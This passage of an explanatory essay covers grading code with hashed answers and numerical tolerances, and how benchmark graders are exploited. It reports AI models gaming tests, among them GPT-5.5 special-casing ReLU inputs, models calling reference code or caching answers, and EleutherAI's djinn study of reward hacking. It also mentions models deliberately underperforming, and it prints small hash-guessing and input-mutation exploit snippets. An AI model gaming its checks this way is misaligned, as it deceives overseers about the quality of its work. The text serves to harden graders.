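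Bricman also argues that a hashmark is a poor tool for training a dangerous model, because an almost correct answer earns nothing and each check is slow. The lack of partial credit is a weaker objection now that developers train coding models on tests that return only a pass or a fail. The slow checks are a better obstacle, but 1,000 cores could run a million one-minute checks in about 17 hours, which a large AI company could easily afford.

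The readable questions are also a risk, because they may draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman suggests mixing in less sensitive questions, although this makes the score somewhat less meaningful. If only a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90 per cent while getting every sensitive question wrong.

### Guessing the answer

Each of the 11 statements in the Otter question is either correct or incorrect, so there are 2^11 = 2,048 possible answers. With the salt and digest from the test file, a student can try them all:

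```python
from hashlib import sha256
from itertools import product

for digits in product("01", repeat=11):
    guess = "".join(digits)
    if sha256((salt + guess).encode()).hexdigest() == published:
        print(guess)
```

A laptop can compute roughly a million of these hashes a second, so the loop finishes in a few thousandths of a second. The hash function is still one-way, but this student doesn't need to reverse it because the list of possible inputs is short enough to hash every one.

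A salt prevents an attacker from reusing work. Without one, an attacker can hash many common answers once, save the results in a table and look up the digest for any question. Bricman uses the question as the salt, so the attacker has to start again for each question. The salt doesn't slow down the guessing loop, because the attacker can read it in the test file, where honest students need it for the same calculation.

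Publishing a hash does little to hide short answers. In a quiz of ten true-or-false questions without salts, a student can compute the hash of `True` and mark every question with that hash as true and the rest as false. If each question has a different salt, the student needs to compute ten hashes. nbgrader's documentation correctly says that salts stop students from recognising the hashes of `True` and `False`, but its template puts the salt in the test code, so students can still compute them.

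A slow hash makes guessing the answer take longer. At Bricman's rate of one hash a minute, trying all 2,048 answers takes about 34 hours on one core. The table compares this with other kinds of question.

| Question | Possible answers | Full search, a million hashes a second | Full search, one hash a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | Under 0.001 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Name a capital city | About 200 | Under 0.001 seconds | About 3 hours |
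| Choose the correct statements from 11 | 2,048 | 0.002 seconds | 34 hours |
| Give a whole number from 0 to 999,999 | 1,000,000 | 1 second | 1.9 years |

The second row resembles an example in Lisbon Data Science Academy's *Wiki*, a guide that uses a hash to hide the answer "Paris" for the capital of France. The last row covers the first Project Euler problem, whose answer has six digits. The Algorithms, a public collection of example programs, checks its Project Euler solutions against SHA-256 digests. Guessing does little harm there because the collection already contains programs that compute the answers.

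Splitting the search across several cores shortens the times in the last column. When each check takes a minute, sixteen cores can try all 2,048 guesses in about two hours, and one student can then send the answer to the whole class. Every honest student still has to wait the full minute for each check. A slower hash lengthens the honest check and the full search by the same factor, so a full search always takes as much computation as 2,048 honest checks.

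Most solvers also know something about the answer. A student who is sure about six of the 11 statements has 2^5 = 32 possibilities left, which take about half an hour to check with the slow hash. Bricman describes a similar attack on hashmarks, in which a language model ranks the possible answers and the attacker hashes the likeliest first. A model that gives the right answer once in 100 attempts would do badly on the test, but its owner could expect to find the answer after about 100 minutes of hashing.

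Bricman concedes that slow hashing and salts are the only defences here. He replies that a hashmark has to make the search take enough computation that attackers prefer other sources, and that a model that finds the answer after a few attempts arguably had some of the knowledge already. This is reasonable when the aim is to keep dangerous facts from spreading, but it helps an instructor less, because a student who guesses the answer gets the same marks as one who understood the question.

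Hashing several answers together makes guessing much harder. Three questions with 11 statements each, combined under one digest, have 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, possible combinations of answers. Trying them all takes 2.4 hours with the ordinary hash and about 16,000 years on one core with the slow one. But students who get a mismatch learn only that they misjudged at least one of the 33 statements.

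The same method suits some programming exercises. If students must count the prime numbers below *x*, the instructor can publish 1,000 values of *x* and one digest of all the outputs. Nobody could plausibly guess all the outputs, but a student whose program fails on one input won't know which. Reporting the number of correct outputs would help that student, but Bricman points out that an attacker could then change one answer at a time and see whether the count changes, much as a contestant can extract labels from a leaderboard.

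When an answer is hard to guess, the digest must also be long enough. The Lisbon example keeps only 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion different digests. A solver who hashed about that many random strings could expect to find one that passes the check without being the answer. This would take about 13 days at a million hashes a second, and less than 20 minutes at a billion.

### Why a commitment cannot replace the hash

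Cryptography has a way to block guessing even when there are few possible answers. A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret now and lets anyone check it when it is revealed later. To commit to an answer *m*, the instructor chooses a long random value *r*, keeps it secret and publishes

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. After the deadline, the instructor reveals *r* and *m*, and students recompute *c*.

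A commitment should be *hiding*, so that nobody can learn anything useful about *m* from *c* alone, and *binding*, so that the instructor cannot later present a different answer that matches *c*. If *r* has 128 bits, a student guessing the Otter answer must try 2,048 possibilities for each of about 3.4 × 10^38 random values. A one-way function could still leak part of its input, so the usual argument for hiding makes the stronger assumption that H behaves like a random function. Binding follows from collision resistance, provided that *r* has a fixed length. Otherwise the instructor could claim that the last few characters of *r* were the start of the answer.

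CS 161's *Introduction to Computer Security Final* (2023), a Berkeley exam paper, includes a game in which students guess the results of eight coin flips before the exam. The paper prints the hash of a commitment as proof that the course staff did not choose the results afterwards. Eight flips have only 256 possible outcomes, so a digest of just the eight letters would be binding, but anyone with a computer could find the outcome at once. Hashing a long secret value with the letters would prevent that.

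The secret value also prevents students from checking their own answers, because a student who has the right *m* cannot compute *c* without *r*. If the instructor publishes *r*, it becomes an ordinary salt, and 2,048 guesses are again enough to find the answer. No other hash function can prevent this, because any program that lets a student check one answer offline can also check the rest. A server can block a student after 20 attempts, but a file on the student's computer cannot enforce a limit. Commitments are therefore more useful to evaluators who want to show later that they did not change a secret test set.

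Sometimes a hash is needed only for binding. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of what language models know, hashed its test files, prompts and grading code before scoring. It accepted a set of results only if their dataset had the same digest. The data are public, so the digests hide nothing. They guard against accidental changes, but they can convince outsiders that nothing was changed only if the developers published the digests, or gave them to someone else, before seeing the scores.

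### Forging the result of a hashed check

A published digest does not protect the program that checks it. nbgrader's hashed tests print "Success!" when they pass, and a student can print the same word with one line of code. The student could also edit the digest or remove the test. According to nbgrader's *Creating and grading assignments*, deleting the tests would be an easy way to get full credit, so nbgrader reverses any changes to them.

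The student's code can still defeat restored tests if both run in the same session. In nbgrader's template, a hashed test first imports the function `sha1` from Python's `hashlib` library. The student's code could replace that function beforehand with one that returns an always-equal object, like those Zhong and colleagues observed. Every comparison would then succeed, whatever the student's answer.

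Checking the answer as text on a trusted machine prevents this and other attacks on the comparison. But if students can't read that machine's files, the grader can compare their answers with the original. The digest is then useful only for giving students feedback while they work at home.

Turner's *How to secure client-side notebook grading in WASM* (2023) discusses whether grading can safely take place on the student's own machine. (WASM, or WebAssembly, is a format for running programs in a web browser.) One feature on Turner's list is encrypted grading code, which would be hidden in the downloaded file. But the student's machine has to decrypt the code to run it, so the student can get the key. Turner's other suggestion is better. Students run the tests locally and submit their work once it passes, and a server then grades it.

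Otter supports this arrangement through Gradescope, a site where students submit assignments. Otter-Grader's *Grading on Gradescope* explains that Otter grades the submission there and checks the scores against those in the student's log. Otter can also run hidden tests, and students who fail one learn that they failed but don't see the test.

A log alone is weaker evidence. *pytest-grader*, a newer tool from okpy, the project behind Berkeley's OK grader, lets instructors lock example tests, which students unlock interactively. It records their attempts in a file that they submit with their code. An instructor might notice hundreds of attempts at one test, but a student can edit the file before submitting it.

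Hashmarks have the same weakness when companies test their own models. A company can claim a perfect score or conceal a good one, and Bricman accepts that the method is useful only to those who want to know what their models can do. He hopes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, will one day let a company prove its model's score. *EnigmaForge* (2026) reports that a benchmark called P⁴Bench already uses such proofs to keep answers private but publicly checkable. Even a proven score could be misleading if the model gave wrong answers on purpose.

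## Why exact-match hashes fail when answers may differ slightly

Hashed checks need an exact match, so they suit the question with 11 statements but not the square-root exercise. A correct program may return 1.41421 where the reference implementation returned 1.414214. The digests of these two strings are unrelated, so comparing them doesn't show whether the numbers are close. Bricman describes this as the primary constraint on hashmarks.

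### Why correct programs disagree

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. The standard double-precision format holds about 16 decimal digits, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to fit. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. Because of the rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

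- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6

The discrepancy tends to grow with longer calculations. A simple loop adds a million numbers one after another, while a GPU splits them among thousands of threads and then combines the partial sums. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) estimates that the error of a parallel sum of *N* numbers grows like ε√*N*, where ε is the rounding error of a single operation. For a million single-precision numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, the paper gives an error of about 0.00012. That calculation uses an ε twice the stated value of 2⁻²⁴, so the figure should be nearer 0.00006. Even so, two correct programs can disagree in the fifth decimal.

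The usual tolerance test compares the submission's output *a* with the expected output *b*:

|*a* − *b*| ≤ atol + rtol·|*b*|

Here atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is an allowance proportional to the size of the expected output. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, uses this test in its `allclose` function, with defaults of 10⁻⁸ for atol and 10⁻⁵ for rtol. For an expected output of 1.414214, the defaults allow a difference of about 0.000014, so 1.41421 passes. The square-root exercise instead sets atol to 0.0001 and rtol to 0.

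The test isn't symmetric, because rtol is multiplied only by the size of *b*, the expected output. With an rtol of 0.1 and an atol of 0, an answer of 9 passes if the expected output is 10, but an answer of 10 fails if the expected output is 9.

To apply the formula, the grader needs the number *b*. If it has only a digest of *b*, it can't compute the difference.

### Rounding before hashing

One remedy is to round both answers before hashing them. Rounded to four decimals, 1.41421 and 1.414214 both become 1.4142, so their hashes match.

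If a grader rounds answers before hashing them, two answers get the same digest only when they round to the same value. With two decimals, 0.12499999 rounds to 0.12 and 0.12500001 rounds to 0.13, so these nearly equal numbers get different digests. But 0.1151 and 0.1249 both round to 0.12 and share a digest, although they are 490,000 times as far apart.

The square-root exercise has this problem. Rounding to four decimals puts a boundary at 1.73205, just below 1.732051, the expected output for the input 3. A program that returns 1.732049 is off by only 0.000002, well within the tolerance of 0.0001, but its answer rounds to 1.7320 while the expected output rounds to 1.7321, so the check fails. The input 7 has the same problem, since its expected output, 2.645751, is just above the boundary at 2.64575.

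Suppose the cells have width *w* and the student's answer differs from the expected output by *d*, which is less than *w*. The check fails if a cell boundary falls between the two numbers. If the expected output is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, this happens with probability *d*/*w*.

A value of 0.001 for *d*/*w* sounds harmless. But if the instructor hashes 1,000 numbers together, a single mismatch changes the digest. If the numbers' positions are independent, the chance of at least one mismatch is

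1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

To bring this below 1 per cent, the instructor would need cells about 100,000 times as wide as the typical error. If the typical error were 0.000002, the cells would be 0.2 wide, and the check could accept 1.89 as the square root of 3.

### Why no fixed rule can work

No rounding rule solves the problem. Suppose a fixed function *f* gives the same value for any two numbers that differ by at most the tolerance τ. A grader that hashed *f*(*x*) instead of *x* would then never reject an answer for a difference within τ.

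Take any two numbers *p* and *q*, with *p* below *q*, and walk from one to the other in steps no longer than τ:

*p*, *p* + τ, *p* + 2τ, …, *q*

Each number is within τ of the next, so *f*(*p*) = *f*(*p* + τ) = … = *f*(*q*). Since *p* and *q* could be any numbers, *f* has the same value everywhere, and the check accepts every answer. For example, with a tolerance of 0.001, it takes 10,000 steps to get from 0 to 10, and *f* has the same value at every step, so it gives 0 and 10 the same value.

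The same argument works for lists of numbers, by changing one entry at a time. It doesn't fully hold for a purely relative tolerance, because steps in proportion to a number's size never reach zero. The function could then have different outputs for positive numbers, negative numbers and zero, but all positive numbers would still share one output, as would all negative numbers.

The proof assumes that answers can take any value in a continuous range. If the correct answers are all whole numbers and a program's error is at most 0.4, no chain of small errors connects 3 to 4, so rounding to the nearest whole number works. The proof also assumes that the instructor chooses *f* without looking at the expected output. But a check for one question only has to accept answers close to one number, so the instructor can publish something that depends on that number.

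### Publishing several digests

A grader can publish the digest of every cell that contains an acceptable answer. With a tolerance of 0.001, the acceptable answers span 0.002. If the cells are also 0.002 wide, this range touches at most two of them, and the student passes by matching either digest.

This check never rejects an answer within the tolerance, but it accepts some that are almost 0.003 away, at the far end of the second cell. Narrower cells reduce this excess but require the instructor to publish more digests, up to 11 if the cells are 0.0002 wide.

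The number of acceptable digests multiplies when one digest covers several outputs. If each of five outputs could fall in either of two cells, there are 2^5 = 32 acceptable combinations, each with its own digest. For 1,000 outputs there can be 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. The instructor could hash each output separately and publish at most 2,000 digests, but a solver could then guess the outputs one at a time.

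### Publishing an offset

A better fix shifts the cells so that one is centered on the expected output. Suppose the expected output is 3.14159 and the tolerance is 0.001.

1. The instructor sets the cell width to twice the tolerance, 0.002.
2. Dividing 3.14159 by 0.002 gives 1570 with a remainder of 0.00159. The number 1570 is the hidden cell, and 0.00159 is the offset.
3. The instructor publishes the width, the offset, a salt and the digest of the salt and 1570.
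4. The student's copy of the test subtracts 0.00159 from the student's answer, divides by 0.002, rounds to the nearest whole number and hashes the result with the salt.

An answer of 3.1425, which is off by 0.00091, gives 1570.455, which rounds to 1570, so the answer passes. An answer of 3.1427, which is off by 0.00111, gives 1570.555, which rounds to 1571, so the answer fails. The check agrees with the ordinary tolerance test except possibly when an answer is off by almost exactly 0.001.

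The digest is still open to guessing. If students know that the answer lies between 0 and 10, they have only 5,000 cells to try, which takes a laptop about 0.005 seconds. Any offline check that accepts answers within 0.001 has this weakness, with or without an offset, because a student can try 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on, and cover the whole range in 5,000 guesses. The offset also reveals the answer's last digits. A student with a rough answer of 3.141 can find the cell, compute 1570 × 0.002 + 0.00159 and hand in 3.14159.

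Longer outputs are much safer against a solver who knows none of the numbers. For 1,000 numbers, the instructor can publish 1,000 offsets and one digest of all the hidden cells. Small errors then cause no false mismatches, and such a solver would have to search 5,000^1000 combinations. But a solver whose program gets 998 of the numbers right has to search for only two, if the solver can tell which two are wrong.

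With a relative tolerance, if the instructor publishes a grid width of 2(atol + rtol·|*b*|), anyone who knows atol and rtol can solve for |*b*|, the magnitude of the expected answer. For positive answers, the instructor can instead build the grid on the logarithm of the answer, where a fixed width corresponds to a fixed percentage.

### Fuzzy commitments and secure sketches

Cryptographers developed this fix for fingerprints and iris scans, which also vary slightly from scan to scan. *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (Juels and Wattenberg, 1999) describes a commitment that a person can open with a value close to the original. The scheme uses an error-correcting code, which is a set of bit patterns, called codewords, that differ from one another in many places, so a decoder can recover the original codeword even if a few of its bits change.

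*EP 1149475 A1*, a European patent application for the scheme, describes mapping the input to a codeword and calculating the offset between the two. For example, a very small code might have only the codewords 000 and 111, with a decoder that picks the majority bit. If the first scan gives 101, the nearest codeword is 111, and the offset records that the middle bits differ. The system stores this offset and the hash of 111. If a later scan gives 001, flipping the middle bit gives 011, which decodes to 111, whose hash matches the stored one. In the number example, the codewords are the multiples of 0.002 and the decoder is rounding.

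*Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008; first version by Dodis, Reyzin and Smith, 2004) gives the general definition of a *secure sketch*. A secure sketch is public information about a secret that reveals little of it but lets anyone with a close enough value recover it exactly. For example, the offset 0.00159 is a sketch of 3.14159. The paper classifies an earlier method that only rounds as roughly a sketch with nothing published. The chain of small steps shows why such a method must sometimes fail.

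They also measure how much a sketch reveals by the drop in min-entropy, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an attacker's best chance of guessing correctly at the first attempt. If all answers from 0 to 10 with five decimals are equally likely, there are a million of them, for a min-entropy of 19.9 bits. The offset leaves 5,000 candidates, or 12.3 bits, a loss of 7.6 bits. A fingerprint from a good reader might have enough bits to stay secret after that loss, but a homework answer has too few even before it.

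Real answers are also less random than this. Dodis and colleagues describe the 1999 scheme as a way to tolerate errors in uniformly distributed passwords, and Schipani and Rosenthal examine non-uniform data in *Coding Solutions for the Secure Biometric Storage Problem*. Most iris systems correct errors in separate chunks of the scan, and *Statistical attack against fuzzy commitment scheme* describes an attack that uses the chunks' statistics to recover cryptographic keys with "alarming low effort". A list of 1,000 offsets also consists of separate chunks. A solver with several flawed programs could take the most common cell for each output, and might recover more of the answer than any one program does.

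### Hashes that reveal closeness

Some hash functions are designed to give similar inputs similar digests, for example to find near-duplicate web pages. An instructor might hope to publish such a digest and accept any answer whose digest is close enough.

If comparing digests shows which of two guesses is nearer to the answer, the solver can test both ends of the range, discard the farther half, and repeat. Thirteen steps are enough to find one cell among 5,000. For 1,000 outputs under one digest, a solver who could adjust them one at a time would need about 13,000 steps, compared with 5,000^1000 combinations for an ordinary hash with offsets. Such a digest would also allow partial credit, which a hashmark does not.

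### Avoiding approximate answers

An instructor who wants to use hashes can choose tasks with exact answers. Instead of computing the square root of 3, students could find the largest whole number whose square is at most 300,000,000. The only correct answer is 17,320, which gives the first four decimals of the root. A program can find it using only whole numbers, but the exercise then no longer teaches students to handle rounding errors, which may have been its purpose.

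A grader could also require bit-for-bit identical floating-point results. On most modern hardware, a basic operation such as addition or division has one correct rounded result, so two programs that perform the same operations in the same order and precision should agree. The requirement has to cover compilers, which may combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, and mathematical libraries, whose sine and exponential functions can differ in the last digit. It also rules out legitimate improvements, such as splitting a long sum among several processors.

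How much trouble exact matching causes depends on the task. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, an agent must speed up existing software in 18 tasks, 16 of which require output that matches the original's bit for bit. Many of those 16 involve encryption, text conversion or image processing, where the output is often whole numbers or bytes. The other two, which use the video tool FFmpeg and the molecular simulator LAMMPS, allow a stated tolerance. The need for exact output rarely held agents back. Across all 18 tasks, 94.3 per cent of the recorded steps produced acceptable output, and 88.2 per cent of those that missed full credit did so only because the code was too slow.

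The simplest alternative is to keep the plain answer on a server, where the grader can apply the tolerance formula directly. The grader still needs a suitable tolerance, and benchmarks of GPU programs show how much this choice matters.

### Exploiting a loose tolerance

KernelBench, the set of GPU tasks whose reused memory held correct answers, compares outputs using the atol and rtol formula. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that KernelBench sets both values to 0.0001 for single precision and 0.01 for 16-bit formats, which keep only two to four decimal digits.

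One task applies softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct output is about 0.0000025. With an atol of 0.01, a program that returns only zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros pass on 4 of the 60 tasks they checked at 16-bit precision, and on 2 at single precision.

Two programs in the team's own experiments benefited from the tolerance. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It was scored as 1.741 times as fast as the standard version, and the team considered it their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output and was scored as 283 times as fast, which looked suspicious because the hardware can't move data that quickly. Neither triggered KernelBench's separate check for cheating, which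 looks for forbidden library calls. The models had not been trained against this check, so these may have been ordinary bugs that the tolerance let through.

Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the size of the whole error by the size of the whole expected output, and accepting the output if the ratio is below 0.02. A program that returns only zeros then gets a ratio of 1, whatever the scale of the expected output. They also check properties that the answer must have, such as rows that add up to 1. However, relative measures work poorly when the expected output is near zero. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is zero for every input. A program that returns zeros is right on those tasks, but the proposed ratio would divide by zero.

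A tolerance that is too loose also lets solvers save time by calculating less precisely. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 GPU tasks, this was the most common exploit. Agents computed in 16 bits, converted the results to 32 bits and submitted them as if they had been computed in single precision. The benchmark's checks caught 259 such programs, or 6.4 per cent of all submissions.

### What a tighter tolerance costs

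Tightening the tolerance can reject honest programs. Zhang and colleagues graded the same programs at two tolerances, counting a task as solved if any of a model's five attempts passed. These are results for three of their seven models on KernelBench's simplest tasks, with speeds relative to PyTorch:

| Model | Solved, tolerance 0.001 | Solved, tolerance 0.0001 | Average speed at 0.001 | Average speed at 0.0001 |
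|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90× | 1.25× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46× | 0.85× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85× | 0.85× |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to valid parallel sums and use a tolerance of 0.001. That is plausible for tasks with long sums, but the scores alone don't show whether a program added numbers in a different order or deliberately gave up precision. The stricter tolerance also made GPT-5.5 look faster, although its programs hadn't changed, because it removed tasks with long sums, on which those programs tended to be slow, from the average.

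One tolerance for every task is therefore a poor compromise. Sarkar (2026) says in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that benchmarks typically set tolerances 10 to 1,000 times looser than programs' actual errors. *SOL-ExecBench* instead runs each reference implementation repeatedly on random inputs, finds the absolute tolerance it needs and adds a 25 per cent margin. It also rejects outputs that are all zeros when the expected output isn't. Agents may still use 16-bit arithmetic internally if they meet the tight tolerance, which is sensible because some tasks don't need more precision.

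In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested KernelBench's check by planting small faults in correct programs. They counted only the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could expose. The check missed 16.9 per cent of these overall, but 78.6 per cent of those that reduced precision. It missed 169 of the 183 faults that made a program store its result as a 16-bit number.

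They used a tolerance of 0.01, while Agarwal et al. and Zhang et al. give KernelBench's single-precision setting as 0.0001. The benchmark may have changed between the studies. The stricter setting would probably catch more of the precision faults, though whether a loss of precision within the stated tolerance is a fault is also debatable.

The choice of inputs matters too. In Du and colleagues' audit, the check detected 4.0 percentage points more faults after they added Zhang and colleagues' hidden inputs, and another 4.5 after they tightened the tolerance to 0.001. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 per cent, partly because it didn't vary the size or memory layout of the inputs. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) recommends checks that need no tolerance,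 such as running a program twice to see whether its output changes. Its verifier disagreed with a looser check 1,501 times, 1,487 of them in the same direction. The paper concludes that the tolerance is a secondary problem, but that doesn't follow, because a check that was merely stricter would also disagree in one direction.

Using larger inputs to keep outputs from being tiny can make correct programs fail. Du and colleagues multiplied the inputs to a sum of 4,096 products by 300, with positive and negative numbers mixed. The large terms mostly cancelled but their rounding errors did not, so the check rejected a correct program. Du and colleagues also reconstructed Sarkar's method of testing with random inputs of widely varying size, and their version rejected correct programs 107 times. Sarkar reports no false rejections among his own 15 correct programs, so the fault may lie in the reconstruction,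 which they based on the paper without the original code.

Du and colleagues ran the reference implementations for two of KernelBench's largest tasks in single precision, as the benchmark does, and again in double precision. The two results differed by more than the tolerance at 352 positions on one task and at 9,379 on the other, where the largest difference was 0.74. A submission that computed the second task more accurately than the reference implementation could therefore fail.

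## Computing expected outputs afresh at grading time

Each time KernelBench grades a program, it draws random inputs and runs the reference implementation on them to compute the expected outputs, so there is no file of them to copy. An instructor can grade the square-root exercise the same way, by drawing five new numbers for each submission and computing their roots during grading. The lookup table that passed the original tests then crashes because it has no entries for the new numbers.

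Fresh inputs also defeat the signalling attack. A student who makes 20 submissions to extract a hidden number gets one binary digit from each of 20 different numbers. The grader can also show students the input their program failed on and the correct answer, since neither will be used again.

### One run with fresh inputs

A grading run has five steps:

1. The grader draws a *seed*, a number from which a random-number generator can produce a whole sequence of inputs, and records it.
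2. It generates the inputs and keeps a copy.
3. It sends another copy to the submission, which runs in its own container, and collects the outputs.
4. It runs the reference implementation on its own copy of the inputs, in a place the submission cannot reach.
5. It compares the two sets of outputs, allowing for the tolerance, and records the verdict.

Nobody should be able to predict the seed, but the instructor must be able to reuse it if a student disputes a mark. CodeChef, a programming-contest site, advises problem setters not to use the system time as the seed, because they couldn't reproduce the test later. The time is also easy to guess. A student who knows how the grader generates inputs and which day it will run could prepare a table of five answers for every second of that day, which is only 432,000 entries.

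The seed isn't safe if the submission runs in the same process as the generator. In Python, one call to `random.seed(0)` resets the shared generator and makes every number it produces afterwards predictable. The grader should therefore draw all the inputs before it loads any submitted code.

### Random inputs in a programming course

Submitty, an open-source grading system from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, offers this design. Maicus, Patel and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Random Input and Automated Output Generation in Submitty*, an abstract for the computing education conference SIGCSE 2020. The instructor supplies a script that generates inputs and a solution to the assignment. When a student submits, Submitty runs the script, then runs the solution on the same inputs to get the expected outputs. If the assignment changes, the instructor only has to update the solution, and Submitty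 produces new expected outputs.

The team tried the system in a Data Structures course with 300 students. Students who reached a target score early in the week received a deadline extension, and some had hard-coded answers to get it. The team compared submissions with those from earlier terms and looked for bugs that the old tests had missed.

Maicus and colleagues conclude that the system "effectively halts" hard-coding. Their two-page abstract gives no rates of hard-coding from before or after the change, so it is weak evidence about how students reacted. The claim is plausible for fully random tests, because a program that only looks up old answers cannot pass them. But Submitty also lets instructors mix random inputs with handwritten ones, and students can still hard-code the answers to those.

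### Answers stored during grading

A submission can also store answers while the grader is running it. This is a particular problem when the grader measures speed, because a reliable measurement takes many calls. If every call has the same input, the program can compute the answer once and return the stored copy from then on.

Zeng and colleagues used this trick to attack their own grader for BoringSSL, a cryptography library that agents must speed up. Caching earlier outputs made one function for AES, a standard encryption method, run 194 times as fast as the unoptimised version, compared with 38 times for the reference solution, which does the encryption every time. The cached outputs were correct, so comparing them with the expected outputs would not have exposed the trick. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call. It also uses different inputs to check correctness and speed,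 so the program can't store answers during the first check and return them in the second.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports a similar trick in programs written by a model being trained to write GPU code. Some of the programs stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned that result when a new input arrived at the same address. The old result belonged to different data, but in a few cases it was close enough to the correct answer to fall within the tolerance and pass. *SOL-ExecBench* counters such caches by copying the inputs, preventing addresses from repeating and running several trials with random inputs.

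New inputs don't help if they produce nearly the same output, so METR removed KernelBench tasks whose outputs varied too little across seeds.

### Altering public tests

A grader can also get new answers by changing existing tests. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, an agent writes a C program that executes Ethereum transactions under 14 successive versions of the blockchain's rules. To guard against memorised answers, the grader runs Ethereum's public tests and variants of them with different account balances or gas limits, which cap the computation that transactions may use.

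Each test compares, among other things, a digest of all the accounts after the transactions. If an account starts with a different balance, the final digest changes completely, so a memorised digest fails. The agent has to execute the transactions to compute the new digest.

These variants are less secure than random inputs because the grader produces the same ones every time, and the team has published its graders along with the tasks. A future model could train on the variants too, so the benchmark's maintainers would have to generate new ones.

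### Access to the reference implementation

A submission that can call the reference implementation gets every answer right, whatever the inputs. In the square-root exercise, this takes one line, `return math.sqrt(x)`, which uses the built-in function the student was supposed to avoid.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes another model trained to write GPU programs, reports frequent cheating of this kind in early experiments with smaller models. In KernelBench, the model sees a reference implementation written with PyTorch and must write a faster version. Some answers copied the reference code or inherited from it. Others contained a faulty new program and an error handler that called PyTorch when the program failed. The developers responded by giving no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations or contained the words `try`, `except` or `pass`. This rule also rejects some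 legitimate programs, but testing on random inputs can't detect the cheating because the outputs are correct.

Removing the reference implementation from the solver's machine is not enough if the solver can bring another copy. Zeng and colleagues attacked a task to write a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a data format, by hiding the official compiler in a compressed file. The submission unpacked it during the build and passed the step. The grader now scans every file the solver can write, including the contents of compressed files.

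### Altering the inputs

Suppose the exercise asks for the square roots of a whole list, and the grader uses the same list for the submission and the reference implementation:

```python
xs = draw_inputs(seed)
got = roots(xs)                    # submission
want = [math.sqrt(x) for x in xs]  # reference implementation
```

Python gives a function the list itself, not a copy. The submission can therefore change the inputs before the grader works out the expected outputs:

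```python
def roots(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        xs[i] = 1
    return [1] * len(xs)
```

The grader then computes the square root of 1 for every case and finds that all the answers match. This works with any seed, and the submission never reads an expected output.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, a research organisation that develops open AI models, includes this flaw in djinn, a set of programming problems for studying how models learn to cheat. Version 0.9 of djinn has 741 problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. A separate "secure" grader checks whether the program works, and a program that passes only the flawed grader has either cheated or passed because the tests were weak. EleutherAI rates altering the inputs as a relatively difficult exploit for the best open-source coding models.

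In one experiment, EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. These figures combine many exploits, so they don't measure how often a model would alter the inputs.

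Running the reference implementation first would stop this attack, but the correct answer would then exist while the submission ran. METR found that o3 could take such an answer from memory. KernelBench exposed answers in the same way by reusing memory. *Kevin* reports that its developers fixed this by running the submission first, but a grader that does this must protect the inputs.

If the submission runs in a separate process, has its own copy of the inputs, and cannot reach the reference implementation's memory, the grader can run the two programs in either order.

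### Inputs from too narrow a range

Random inputs are of little use if they all have something in common. KernelBench normally draws its input numbers between 0 and 1. One task asks for a program that computes ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Since none of these inputs is negative, the correct output is always the same as the input.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had exploited this. Its program returned the input unchanged when it had the same dimensions as the test input, which gave a measured speed-up of 374 times. For any other dimensions it computed ReLU properly, so testing it on other sizes would not have exposed the shortcut.

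The team's hidden tests keep the dimensions and change the numbers, using the original inputs and those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negated inputs caught most of the failures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a solver could anticipate these fixed changes, and suggest having a language model read each program and devise inputs to break it.

They also had two AI models review 453 programs that had passed the new tests and beaten PyTorch. The team checked the six programs that both reviewers flagged and found that four were cheats. It then asked for new programs without showing the models the test inputs or settings, and those cheats disappeared. It can therefore be worth hiding how the grader generates its inputs too, although an honest solver may need some of the same details to optimise a program.

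### Checking a property of the answer

Some tasks need no expected output at all, because the grader can check the answer against the input. To check a claimed square root *y* of *x*, it can test whether

(*y* − 0.0001)² ≤ *x* ≤ (*y* + 0.0001)²

For any *y* of at least 0.0001, this check is the same as requiring *y* to be within 0.0001 of the true root, but the grader only has to multiply. A simpler check, that *y*² is close to *x*, would accept −3.162278 as the square root of 10.

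For a sorting exercise, the grader can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Both conditions matter, and the second has to count repeated items. If the input is [3, 1, 3], weaker checks accept wrong answers:

| What the grader checks | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| The items are in order | [] |
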